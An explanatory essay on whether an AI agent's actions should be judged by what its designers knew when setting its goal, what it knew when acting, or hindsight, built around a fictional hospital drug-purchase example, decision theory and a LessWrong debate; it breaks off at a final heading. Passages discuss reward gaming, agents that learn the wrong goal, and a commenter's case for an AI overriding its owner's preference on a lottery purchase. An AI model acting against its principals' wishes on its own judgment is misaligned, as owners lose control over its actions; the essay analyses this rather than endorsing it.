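# Should an AI agent be judged by what its designers knew when they set its goal?

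## What is the question, and why do the possible answers differ?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. People give it that goal as a written instruction, a set of rules, or a reward signal during training (a number that goes up when the system does what they want). AI alignment is the field that studies how to get such systems to pursue what their designers intend. An alignment failure occurs when the system pursues something else, rather than pursuing the intended goal and falling short through a mistake or bad luck. People disagree about exactly how to separate the two, partly because they disagree about what information to use when judging the system.

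An AI agent acts after its designers set its goal. "Designers" here means anyone who fixes the goal, including a user who types an instruction. Before the agent acts, a price may change or a study may come out, and the agent may learn of it when the designers have not, and then do something they did not expect. To judge whether the agent acted rightly, a reviewer has to decide whether to use what the designers knew when they set the goal, what the agent knew when it acted, or everything that has come out since. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised roughly this question in 2024, objecting that the post *On predictability, chaos and AIs that don't game our goals* left out what an agent can learn between receiving its goal and acting on it.

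The interval hardly matters for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but it matters more for the background agents that several AI companies introduced in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic presentó Claude Duet, un asistente de IA* (2026), Google showed one in May, Meta and OpenAI followed in September, and Anthropic opened a limited trial of Claude Duet in October. Duet checks a user's connected accounts every few hours and keeps working while the user's phone is off. It can also buy things, although Anthropic designed it to ask permission before it pays, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports. Asking permission only partly closes the gap, because the user sees the proposed purchase but may not have read what led the agent to propose it. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment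 in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

### The timeline and the three standards

Four things happen, in this order:

1. The designers fix the agent's goal, reward or instructions. Call this moment specification time.
2. New information arrives.
3. The agent chooses an action, with whatever it has learned since step 1. Call this action time.
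4. People judge the action, often knowing by then how it turned out.

The information in step 2 is "future" information only relative to step 1, when the designers specify the goal. The agent already has it by step 3, so the question does not require a machine that can foresee events.

A reviewer at step 4 can choose among three standards:

- The specification-time standard judges the action by what the designers knew and believed when they set the goal.
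- The action-time standard judges it by the evidence the agent had when it acted.
- The hindsight standard judges it by how things turned out.

All three answers assume the same goal. Two reviewers can fully agree on what the designers wanted and still reach opposite verdicts, because they apply that goal to different facts.

A related idea, the informed-designer test, is to judge the agent by what its designers would have wanted done if they had known what the agent knew. The test combines the designers' values with the agent's information. In most everyday cases it gives the same answer as the action-time standard, but the two can differ when the agent's information would have changed what the designers wanted, not just how to get it. For example, a hospital might ask for the best drug for a certain ward, but would drop the request if it learned that the ward was about to close.

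Writers on alignment often use only two standards. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) contrasts judgement *ex ante* (in advance) with judgement *ex post* (after the fact), and argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned. The paper's example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given what people knew and intended then, the invention might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers severely harmed society decades later, the same invention would then count as misaligned under a test based purely on consequences. This objection to hindsight is fair, but "what people knew at the time" is ambiguous whenever the goal is older than the action. It could refer to when the goal was set or when the system acted, and the contrast between *ex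 ante* and *ex post* does not distinguish the two.

Game theory's terms ex-ante, interim and ex-post closely match the specification-time, action-time and hindsight standards. They describe phases of a Bayesian game, a mathematical model of people who make choices while each holds some private information, as card players do. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes, divides such a game into these three phases. In the ex-ante phase, no player has seen any private information, and each averages over everything that might be the case. In the interim phase, each player has learned her own private information and averages over what she still does not know. In the ex-post phase, everything is known, so no averaging is needed. The same players go through all the phases of a game, whereas here the designers occupy the first and the agent the second, and they may never share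 what they know.

### Prior, expected value and policy

Three notions recur in any careful treatment of the question.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possibilities before seeing a piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for updating it. The person sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. If one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another beforehand, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

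The *expected value* of an action, which philosophers and economists usually call expected utility, is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, so the walker should take it.

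That formula doesn't specify which probabilities to use, or from what time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions personal degrees of belief, objective chances, and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, and notes that the mathematics doesn't require any of them. Suppose a noon forecast cuts the chance of rain to 0.3. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 7, and the walker who leaves it behind is right by the noon forecast but wrong by the morning one. The disagreement about AI agents is likewise about which probabilities to use, and from what time.

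A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. "Take the umbrella" is a single action, while "take the umbrella if the forecast chance of rain is above one half" is a policy, and the best one given the walker's values. Someone can write down a full policy without knowing which of its branches the agent will use.

### The hospital's drug order

The hospital in this example is fictional, and the example and its numbers are the author's own.

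In January a hospital tells a purchasing agent to buy the drug that serves patients best. There are two candidates. Drug A is worth 10 if it is safe and −40 if it is unsafe. Drug B, an older product, is always worth 4. The designers give A a 0.9 chance of being safe, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. This is higher than 4, so they expect the agent to buy A.

In March, before placing the order, the agent reads a new safety report on A. Reports of this type raise an alarm for 80% of unsafe drugs and for 5% of safe ones. The hospital and the agent would both accept those rates, but nobody at the hospital has seen the report.

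Out of 1,000 such orders, A would be unsafe in 100, and the report would raise an alarm in 80 of those. A would be safe in the other 900, and the report would raise a false alarm in 45. So after an alarm, the chance that A is unsafe is 80/125, or 0.64. The expected value of A is then 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × (−40) = −22, so the agent buys B. If the report raises no alarm, the chance that A is unsafe drops to about 0.02, the expected value of A is nearly 9, and the agent buys A as the designers expected.

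| What happens | Probability | Agent buys | Specification-time standard | Action-time standard | Hindsight standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, A is unsafe | 0.08 | B | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Alarm, A is safe | 0.045 | B | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No alarm, A is unsafe | 0.02 | A | Right | Right | Wrong |
| No alarm, A is safe | 0.855 | A | Right | Right | Right |

The table has no separate column for the informed-designer test because, in this case, it gives the same result as the action-time standard in every row. Designers who had read the report would also have calculated −22 and wanted B.

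In 85.5% of orders the choice of standard makes no difference, which is probably why people can go a long time without noticing that they have made one. In the remainder the verdicts split. By the specification-time standard the agent errs in 12.5% of orders, namely whenever there is an alarm. By the hindsight standard it errs in 6.5%, and only some of these are the same orders. By the action-time standard it never errs, because it always takes the better option on the evidence in front of it. (That is a fact about this agent and not a free pass for all agents. One that read the alarm and bought A regardless would fail the action-time standard every time it did so, and would have a spotless record by the specification-time standard.)

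The second row, which deserves the most attention, has an alarm, the agent buys B, and A turns out to have been safe all along. The hospital gets 4 when it could have had 10. The purchase is wrong by the designers' January figures and wrong in hindsight, and right only by the action-time standard. The first two verdicts agree by accident, so their agreement does not strengthen the case against the purchase. The January verdict leaves out the alarm, which the agent knew about, and the hindsight verdict includes the fact that the alarm was false, which the agent did not know. Because the agent could not tell this row from the first, where buying B spares patients an unsafe drug, any agent that buys B there will also buy it here.

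The January beliefs also conflict with the agent's choice less than the table suggests. The table applies those beliefs to a single action, buying B. In January the designers could instead have adopted a policy of buying A unless a safety report raised an alarm. By their own January probabilities, that policy is better than always buying A, by an amount that depends on the value of the extra information. The agent did what that policy prescribes. Brown University's notes prove a general version of this result for games, which is that a set of strategies is in equilibrium ex ante if and only if it is in equilibrium at the interim stage. This is because the ex-ante average consists of interim averages, one for each thing a player might learn, so a rule that leads to a bad choice after some possible observation cannot be the best rule overall.

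The proof relies on a common prior, which means that all the players start from the same probabilities and any later difference in belief comes from a difference in information. The notes call this a strong assumption. The hospital example also relies on it. If the agent had started out thinking that half of all new drugs are unsafe, it would have valued A at −15 and bought B without opening any report, and its disagreement with its designers would have been about priors.

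### What an unexpected action is evidence of

Suppose the hospital's managers expected the agent to buy A, and all they see is the invoice for B. The agent may have pursued the right goal with information they lack. Or it may have the wrong goal. Its training may have taught it to spend as little as possible, in which case it would have bought B, which is cheaper, whatever the report contained. Say the managers gave this second possibility a probability of 0.05 before the order went out.

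If they judge by January's beliefs, they will conclude that a sound agent would have bought A. They will then take the invoice for B as proof that the goal is wrong, and their probability of a wrong goal will rise from 0.05 to 1. If they know that a safety report came out but have not read it, they should expect a sound agent to buy B in 12.5% of cases. The probability of a wrong goal then rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125), or about 0.30, which justifies investigating the agent but not shutting it down. If they read the report and find the alarm, the probability stays at 0.05, because a sound agent and one that only minimizes cost would both have bought B. If they read it and find no alarm, the probability rises to 1, and in this case the conclusion is justified.

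So the same purchase can be conclusive evidence of a wrong goal or no evidence at all, depending on what information people use to judge it. Some researchers have already made that choice in their definitions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computers, judges each proposed action from the user's instruction, the history so far and what the agent currently observes, before anyone can see the consequences. By that standard, buying B after an alarm is acceptable. Once the managers have read the alarm, learning in June that A had been safe after all leaves the figure at 0.05, because neither kind of agent could have known that in March.

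## Does an unpredictable future prevent designers from setting a sound goal?

In the hospital example, the designers could have written a good policy in January because they knew what a safety report is and how often such reports err. Real designers often know far less about what is coming. The 2024 LessWrong post *On predictability, chaos and AIs that don't game our goals* argues that this ignorance rules out sound goals almost entirely, because nobody can foresee how a complex world will develop and so nobody can write a goal that an AI system will not eventually game. A system games a goal when it scores well on the stated measure but misses what the designers wanted. If this argument is right, it hardly matters whose information people use to judge the agent, because its goal was defective before any new information arrived.

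Commenters call him Alejandro, and he is probably the applied mathematician profiled in *Alejandro Tlaie Boria* on the European Institute of Public Administration's website.

### The argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complex system, such as a power grid or a brain, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow until long-range forecasts are worthless.
2. When a forecast fails, people cannot tell whether they left out a relevant variable or measured a known one too coarsely. They therefore cannot compile a complete list of what matters.
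3. Developers who use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a reward signal, get a system that pursues only what the reward includes.
4. The reward will leave out something that matters, and the system will eventually exploit the omission.

Alignment researchers had long worried about forgotten variables. He adds the problem of imprecise starting conditions, which produce the same failed forecasts and so make forgotten variables harder to find.

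### How far ahead can anyone predict?

The claim about growing errors is correct for many systems. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting point grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses pinball to show how quickly this happens. In its example, a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table, and a second ball travels beside it, a tiny distance *d* away. Because the disks are round, the balls hit surfaces that face in slightly different directions, and they bounce off in directions that differ by twice that angle. When they reach the next disk, they are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart, where *R* is the radius of each disk and *L* is the gap between disks. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each collision.

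After *n* collisions, the error is at least 5ⁿ times its starting size. An error of one millionth of a disk's width grows to the full width after about nine collisions, since 5⁹ is about two million. Beyond this point, called the prediction horizon, the forecast is too imprecise to show whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four collisions, because four collisions multiply the error by 625. On a disk 4 cm wide, that measurement would have to locate the ball to within less than the width of an atom. AI Impacts treats the size of an atom as the limit of precision and concludes that nobody can predict the ball's path for more than 12 collisions. More intelligence would not help, because the geometry is already easy and the prediction fails for lack of data.

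The horizon applies to some questions about a system and not to others. Within about two weeks, weather simulations become less accurate than the historical average for the same place and season, but that average stays useful for years. AI Impacts notes that when people cannot predict exactly what a chaotic system will do, they can often still predict something about it, perhaps the statistics of its motion. A farmer can choose a crop using weather statistics, but a couple choosing a date for an outdoor wedding next June would need an exact forecast, which isn't available that far ahead.

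People also get good results in chaotic systems without long forecasts. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it out of areas where it bounces unpredictably. The instruction "score as many points as possible" is clear to them. How far ahead they can predict the ball's path affects how they carry out the instruction, but it isn't a reason to change it.

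### The thermostat

One commenter on the post made a similar point with a thermostat. Its owner wants the room at, say, 20 degrees, and the thermostat turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. The owner doesn't need to forecast next month's temperatures to state this goal, and the thermostat doesn't game it. The commenter accepted that gaming is a real problem, and that it gets worse as rewards become more complex and less perfect proxies for what people want, but he disputed the claimed cause.

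He also argued that people would face the same risks from advanced AI even if they could perfectly forecast every physical system except the AI itself, because they would still have no reliable way to state everything they care about and get a system to adopt it.

The post's author replied that he meant advanced, general-purpose AI, and that a thermostat works only because its owner can clearly describe what he cares about. With more complex goals, he argued, nobody can be sure of having such a description, because nobody can be sure which variables the forecasts leave out. He granted that perfect forecasting would not be enough to prevent gaming, but maintained that it was necessary.

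This reply confuses what designers care about with the variables that predict it. In the hospital example, the hospital cares about its patients. The safety report helps predict how they will fare, and so might a hundred other variables that nobody at the hospital has thought of. The hospital doesn't have to list these variables to tell the agent to buy the drug that serves patients best. If the agent overlooks one, it will forecast badly and may buy the wrong drug, but this would be an honest mistake about the world. Gaming requires the agent's target to differ from the designers' target, and a bad forecast doesn't create that difference.

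### Does unpredictability affect outer alignment?

Another commenter went further and claimed that the difficulty of predicting the future has no bearing on outer alignment, the problem of specifying a reward that matches the intended goal. The commenter reasoned that a designer who judges actions by their consequences can assign a value to each possible future state. A less predictable world makes the agent's calculation harder by adding branches to weigh, but it doesn't change the value of each end state. A designer who judges actions by rules, such as a rule against lying, needs forecasts even less.

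The post's author asked what such a tree of possible futures is good for if its branches are wrong predictions. This is a fair question about decisions, since an agent with the right values and bad forecasts will choose badly. But it does not refute the commenter's claim. In the hospital example, the alarm in March changed the agent's probabilities and therefore its choice, but not the values the designers had put on each result.

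"No bearing at all" is still too strong, for two reasons. The first is that people don't always know what they want until a situation arises. The same commenter said it would be unfair to blame alignment for this, since the trouble is the person's own lack of clarity. The post's author answered that this is itself a kind of bad prediction. He has a point, at least for people who would have formed a clear preference if they had foreseen the situation.

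The other reason is that designers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward a stand-in for it. Even the thermostat relies on a stand-in, because it responds to the temperature at its sensor rather than throughout the room. If someone later puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. An owner who had foreseen the lamp would have put the sensor elsewhere.

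### Is later information good enough?

The commenter who made the claim about outer alignment also raised the objection that an agent will act on the best information available at the time. (He went on to suggest judging the agent by what people would want in its place, to which the post's author objected that nobody could take in everything an agent in a financial market would know.)

The author answered that even the best information available later may be insufficient, because the agent may still lack a variable or a precise enough measurement. Its information would be good enough only if the results of its action fell within the prediction horizon. Designers would therefore have to break every long-term goal into pieces short enough to forecast, and he was unsure whether they could.

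How much this unpredictability matters depends on whether the agent can keep measuring and correcting. Suppose that after every third collision, a pinball player can measure the ball's position to within a millionth of a disk's width and nudge the ball. Between measurements the error grows by a factor of 125, to about one eight-thousandth of the width, and the next measurement brings it back down to a millionth. The player can continue indefinitely without forecasting more than three collisions ahead. Engineers similarly use fast sensors and frequent small corrections to control unstable processes, such as the hot plasma in a fusion reactor.

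The approach fails when the agent has to commit once to something whose result is too far ahead to predict. Releasing an organism into the wild or signing a thirty-year contract with no exit clause might be such a case. Having better information when it acts helps the agent somewhat, but maybe not enough, and here the post's author is right. His point also counts against the designers, though, since they had to forecast the same result from further in advance and usually with less data. It shows that some agents will produce bad outcomes even though their goals are sound.

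### Actions, outcomes and properties

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three things that a designer might want to foresee. In the hospital's case they are:

- *The agent's action.* Will it buy A or B? In January the designers can only say that it will buy A with probability 0.875, because the choice depends on a report that nobody has written yet.
- *The outcome.* Will patients receive an unsafe drug? The designers can't know this either, but they can work out the odds. If the agent always bought A, the chance would be 10%. If it switches to B after an alarm, the chance is 2%.
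- *A property that holds whatever the agent learns.* For example, the agent never buys A after an alarm. The designers can insist on this without any view on whether an alarm will come.

The policy that makes the agent's action harder to predict also makes it less likely to supply an unsafe drug. An agent that always bought A would be completely predictable but five times as likely to supply an unsafe drug.

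*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a related case for forecasting indicators such as safety and performance instead of a system's full behaviour. People often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced or foreseen. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want surprising wording but still want to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive. The paper also describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average score of 62.5%. One system's failures can be predicted quite well from how winding the road is, so its operators can keep it off winding roads. Two others fail in no simple pattern, which makes the same average much less useful. Such predictions rest on past cases, however, and may fail when a new kind of situation arises after designers set the goal.

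### Is it enough to know the goal?

According to a well-known argument, designers can skip most of this forecasting because they need only know the agent's goal and can leave the moves to the agent. Nobody watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, could reliably predict its next move. But people who knew it was trying to win and was very good at Go could predict that it would probably win.

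Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider predicting AI systems a more fundamental problem than aligning them, call this argument intriguing but fallacious. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output. But designers do have to predict whether the system's behaviour will tend towards acceptable results, and to do so from its goal, they must first know its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three accounts of what a system's goal, or utility function, might be:

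- It may be a summary of what the system tends to do, in the sense in which rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. Using the goal to predict the behaviour is then circular.
- It may be something that the system learned in training. In that case designers can't be sure what it learned. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors, and once it has access to paint it may start painting the ground.
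- It may be something that engineers built in directly. Knowing it would then solve the problem, but they regard such built-in goals as a technological fantasy for the systems most likely to lead to general AI.

The charge of circularity seems overstated, because a summary of past behaviour can support a prediction about new behaviour. If a rabbit has usually eaten the carrots it was given, we can predict that it will probably eat the next one.

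The red-paint example is harder to answer. AlphaGo's observers had seen it play, and each new game closely resembled the earlier ones. A general-purpose agent will meet situations unlike any in its training, where its record is weaker evidence of its goal. Go is also a favourable case because both players can see the whole board and a stone stays where the player puts it. In a chaotic market, even a highly skilled agent with a known goal may lose.

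So designers can rely on knowing an agent's goal instead of predicting its moves, provided that they have good evidence of the goal and that the agent's skill is enough to secure the result. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection is about whether the agent has the goal that its designers specified, a problem that can arise even when they specified it well.

### Can designers guarantee anything?

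If designers can't be sure what an agent has learned to want, guarantees about its properties become more attractive. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. The proof uses the halting problem, which no procedure can solve because it requires deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. An AI system could run an arbitrary program and then harm people if that program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such a system was safe would therefore also solve the halting problem.

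Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no general procedure can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Engineers do this by building programs they can check. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that highly capable systems may be able to run any computation, so the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that such a system is safe.

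They also offer their own, broader argument that no simple procedure can predict whether an intelligent system's deliberation will lead to harm. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If such a procedure existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the answer early, contradicting that assumption.

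Even if this is right, some guarantees can hold however the deliberation comes out. Suppose the hospital's payment system rejects every order above a fixed sum. The agent can know in advance that no larger order will go through, even though it still has to work out which drug to buy. But a spending limit does little to ensure that patients get the better drug. The hospital most wants the agent to buy whichever drug is better on the evidence it has. That requirement covers kinds of evidence that nobody thought of in January, but it is much harder to enforce or check.

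### What survives of the argument

Designers don't need to list everything that affects an outcome to say which outcome they want, so the argument fails. Its conclusion still holds for many real rewards, because designers often build their own forecasts into them.

Suppose the hospital wants its patients to live longer. It can't wait ten years to reward the agent for each purchase, so it rewards something it can measure within weeks, such as a fall in blood pressure. This reward relies on a forecast that drugs that lower blood pressure also lengthen lives. Then a new drug appears that lowers blood pressure but damages the heart. An agent that pursues the reward will keep buying the drug even after reading a report about the heart damage, because the report doesn't change the agent's forecast of the drug's effect on blood pressure. An agent that pursued longer lives would stop buying the drug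 after reading the same report.

Unpredictability does make this problem worse. The longer the delay between an action and the result designers care about, the more they have to rely on early signs, and the more can happen to break the link between those signs and the result. Better information at the time of action won't help an agent whose reward gives it no reason to use that information.

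## Why judge the agent by what it knew?

Suppose the designers have avoided that problem, and the hospital's agent really does want whatever is best for the patients. The case for judging it by the action-time standard then runs like this:

1. The designers want good results. They expected a particular action only because they thought it would bring the best one.
2. Someone who chooses with more information does at least as well, on average, as someone who chooses with less.
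3. When the agent acts, it has the designers' information and some more.
4. So an agent with the right goal will sometimes depart from the action its designers expected, and will serve them better by doing so.
5. A departure is therefore no evidence, by itself, that the agent has the wrong goal.

Premise 1 holds for most instructions but not all. For example, a hospital that has promised its supplier to buy A wants that purchase partly for its own sake. Step 5 holds in full only for a reviewer who has seen the agent's evidence. Managers who know that a report came out but haven't read it should still become more suspicious when they see the invoice for B, as the earlier rise from 0.05 to 0.30 showed. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a theorem.

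### Good's theorem

The theorem answers a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 and that Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor is thinking of backing a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and a different probability given that fact and many others. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the one that uses more evidence.

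The same puzzle arises in the hospital example. The chance that drug A is unsafe is 0.1 on January's evidence and 0.64 after the alarm, and neither figure is mistaken. Anyone who judges the agent by the March figure of 0.64 needs a reason to prefer it.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied one in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of the best choice. The proof is short:

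1. Let *a* be the action that looks best before the observation. For each possible observation *e*, let *a*(*e*) be the action that looks best after it.
2. After any *e*, the expected value of *a*(*e*) is at least that of *a*, because *a* is still available and *a*(*e*) is the best of what is available.
3. Multiply both sides by the probability of *e* and add up over all the possible observations. The left side becomes the expected value of looking first and then choosing. The right side becomes the expected value of *a*, because averaging over everything one might learn gives back the original expectation.

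In symbols, Σ P(*e*) × max EV(action | *e*) ≥ max EV(action), where EV is expected value and each maximum is over the available actions.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the inequality with an analogy to taxes. A government that wants to maximize total income could impose the one tax regime that works best nationwide, or give each state the regime that works best there. The state-by-state scheme yields at least as much income in every state, and therefore at least as much in total. Each state in the analogy corresponds to a possible observation.

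*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) gives an even shorter argument that having information can't make someone's best policy worse, because they can always ignore it.

Evidence has no value if the same action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. The hospital's agent should prefer A as long as the chance that A is unsafe is below 12%, where both drugs are worth 4. A report that could only move this chance from 10% to 9% or 11% would be worth nothing to the hospital, however accurate it was.

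Others proved such a result before Good. Torsell mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage. Hosiasson gave two versions. One compares expected gains calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, as Good's theorem does. The other assumes that these probabilities match the real frequencies of events, and concludes that over a series of bets the better-informed bettor will actually gain at least as much as a less-informed one. A hospital cares about actual gains, and to get to them from expected gains it needs reasonably accurate figures for how often drugs are unsafe and how often reports err.

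Good also considered the objection that his proof shows only that people should gather new evidence, not that they should use the evidence they already have. He replied that looking something up in one's own records is an observation, so the same proof covers it. An AI agent that orders A without opening the safety report in its inbox has therefore passed up something valuable, if opening the report takes almost no time or effort.

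Two extensions bring the theorem closer to what agents do. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that when an agent acts over time and may recall only some of its past observations, recalling more never lowers the expected value of its best next action. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. For example, an agent with only a blurred scan of the report might be 90% sure that the report contains an alarm.

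### What the report is worth

In the hospital's case the calculation goes as follows:

- **Without the report**, the agent buys A, which has an expected value of 5.
- **With the report**, the agent buys B after an alarm and A otherwise. An alarm has probability 0.125 and leads to a value of 4. No alarm has probability 0.875 and leads to an expected value of about 8.86. The average is 8.25.
- **With perfect knowledge**, the agent would buy A in the 90% of cases where it is safe and B in the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

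So the report is worth 3.25 per order, about three-quarters of what perfect knowledge would be worth.

These are averages, and a false alarm still leaves the hospital worse off than if the agent had never read the report. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip, which might mislead even though listening to it is better in expectation.

The theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing by getting the evidence. If the agent has to delay the order until the report arrives, and patients lose more than 3.25 from the delay, it should buy A without waiting. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be updated on evidence. Wheeler describes lore among them that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden loss of this kind. Some of the conditions below show that this lore is too optimistic.

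### Is the agent's information really better?

Premise 3 assumes that the agent has all the designers' information and more. When each side knows something the other doesn't, it is harder to say whose information is better.

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information, or experiment, is better than another for every possible decision. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) takes its definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever is at stake, people can use it to achieve any level of risk they could achieve with the other. A central result is that the less informative experiment is then equivalent to the more informative one with noise added.

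Suppose a careless clerk summarizes the safety report for the agent and leaves out half of the alarms at random. Orders placed from the summary are worth about 6.6 on average, compared with 5 when the agent has no report and 8.25 when it reads the original. Changing the values of the two drugs would change these numbers, but the summary would never be worth more than the original.

Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. A second safety report might raise an alarm for 90% of unsafe drugs but also for 20% of safe ones. It would miss fewer unsafe drugs than the first report but raise more false alarms. With the hospital's values, it is worth less than the first report, because orders based on it average 7.88. But if an unsafe drug were worth −400 instead of −40, the first report would be useless, since the agent would buy B regardless of the report's result and get 4. The second report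 would raise the average to 4.28. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that when there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, we can compare sources entirely in terms of these two kinds of error.

So reading a lot does not make an agent better informed than its designers in the sense the argument needs. A pharmacist may know that patients on one ward react badly to B without ever having written it down. The theorem gives a reason to prefer someone with both the agent's report and the pharmacist's knowledge of the ward, but no reason to prefer either of them over the other.

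### Endorsing a policy and endorsing an action

When the agent's evidence does include the designers', much of the dispute between January's beliefs and March's disappears. In January, the designers would answer "A" if someone asked them which drug to buy. But they could also be asked how the agent should respond to a report that doesn't exist yet. There are four possible policies, and January's probabilities are enough to rank them:

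| Policy | Expected value, by January's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Buy A unless there is an alarm | 8.25 |
| Always buy A | 5 |
| Always buy B | 4 |
| Buy A only if there is an alarm | 0.75 |

The designers would choose the policy at the top. They can prefer A as a single action and also prefer a policy that sometimes buys B, without changing any of their probabilities. In January they already believed that A would have a 64% chance of being unsafe if a report raised an alarm. In March the agent learned only that there had been an alarm.

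As in the Bayesian games described earlier, the best policy picks the best action after each observation if the designers and the agent start from the same probabilities and agree on how often reports are wrong.

Reviewers who apply the specification-time standard can thus reach opposite verdicts on the same purchase. The designers' January beliefs favoured the policy that led to buying B, but did not favour buying B itself. It is better to ask about the policy, because the designers were delegating a decision that the agent would make later and with more evidence. If they corrected the agent every time it bought B after an alarm, it might learn to buy A regardless of alarms, which by their own January figures would cost them 3.25 per order.

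Ahmed and Salow reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think "look before you leap" can be bad advice even when looking is free, and recommend making one's action depend on the answer to a question. The hospital's best policy does this by making the action depend on whether the report raised an alarm.

One objection, from the discussion of *On predictability, chaos and AIs that don't game our goals*, is that nobody could take in everything an agent in a financial market would know. Thinking about policies also helps with this objection. People would need to take in all that information to approve each trade, but they can approve the rule "make the trade with the highest expected value on the evidence" without seeing the evidence, provided they trust the agent to follow it.

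Trust matters because people can't inspect most real policies branch by branch. The hospital's policy has two branches, but an agent that reads thousands of documents could receive more combinations of evidence than anyone could list. Its designers can only approve a short description of what it does, which may leave out branches they would have rejected.

### The lottery ticket

In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents, takes the idea of judging by policies further. Demski argues that a helper should do what the person it helps would prefer, based on that person's beliefs as well as their values. Those beliefs needn't be well informed. The person judges how good it would be for the helper to take an action if the helper were in a particular state of knowledge. Demski therefore expects such a helper to behave most of the time as if it had learned from its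 evidence. For example, if people trust certain machine-learning algorithms more than themselves, the helper can run those algorithms and use their output.

One commenter objected with the example of an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers, perhaps because it has run an enormously complex simulation. The commenter thought the system should buy the ticket, even though its owner, who doesn't know it has the numbers, would prefer it not to. It would be better still if the system could explain itself first, but the example assumes it can't.

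Demski replied that the owner's beliefs may already favour the purchase. If the owner thinks the system is well calibrated about lottery numbers, meaning that the numbers it calls 90% certain win about 90% of the time, the owner will like the policy of buying a ticket when the system is that confident. If the owner thinks the system is usually wrong about lotteries, the owner has no reason to want it to buy one.

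Suppose a ticket costs $2, the prize is $10 million, and a random ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning. A random ticket is then worth 10 cents, so the owner is right to object to buying one. But if the system's confident predictions came true just once in a million times, a ticket bought on its advice would be worth $10. Counting only the money, the owner should approve the policy if they trust those predictions to come true at least once in five million times.

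This makes the lottery an unusually easy case, since the owner can lose only $2 and might win millions. If the system staked the owner's savings on an even-money bet, it would have to be right more than half the time. An owner could reasonably let the same system buy the ticket but not place the bet.

The two sides still disagree about what a system should do when it is right but its owner distrusts it. The commenter thought it should buy the ticket anyway. Demski thought that people shouldn't want an AI system to act in ways they have good reason to consider unreliable. The commenter answered that an unreliable system is pursuing the goal badly, which is no objection to a system that pursues it well. That is true, but an owner who can't tell the two systems apart has to choose one policy for both. The agent's knowledge determines which action would be best for the owner, but the owner has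 reason to allow that action only if they trust the agent. How people could check an agent's claim to know more is a separate problem.

### What the argument depends on

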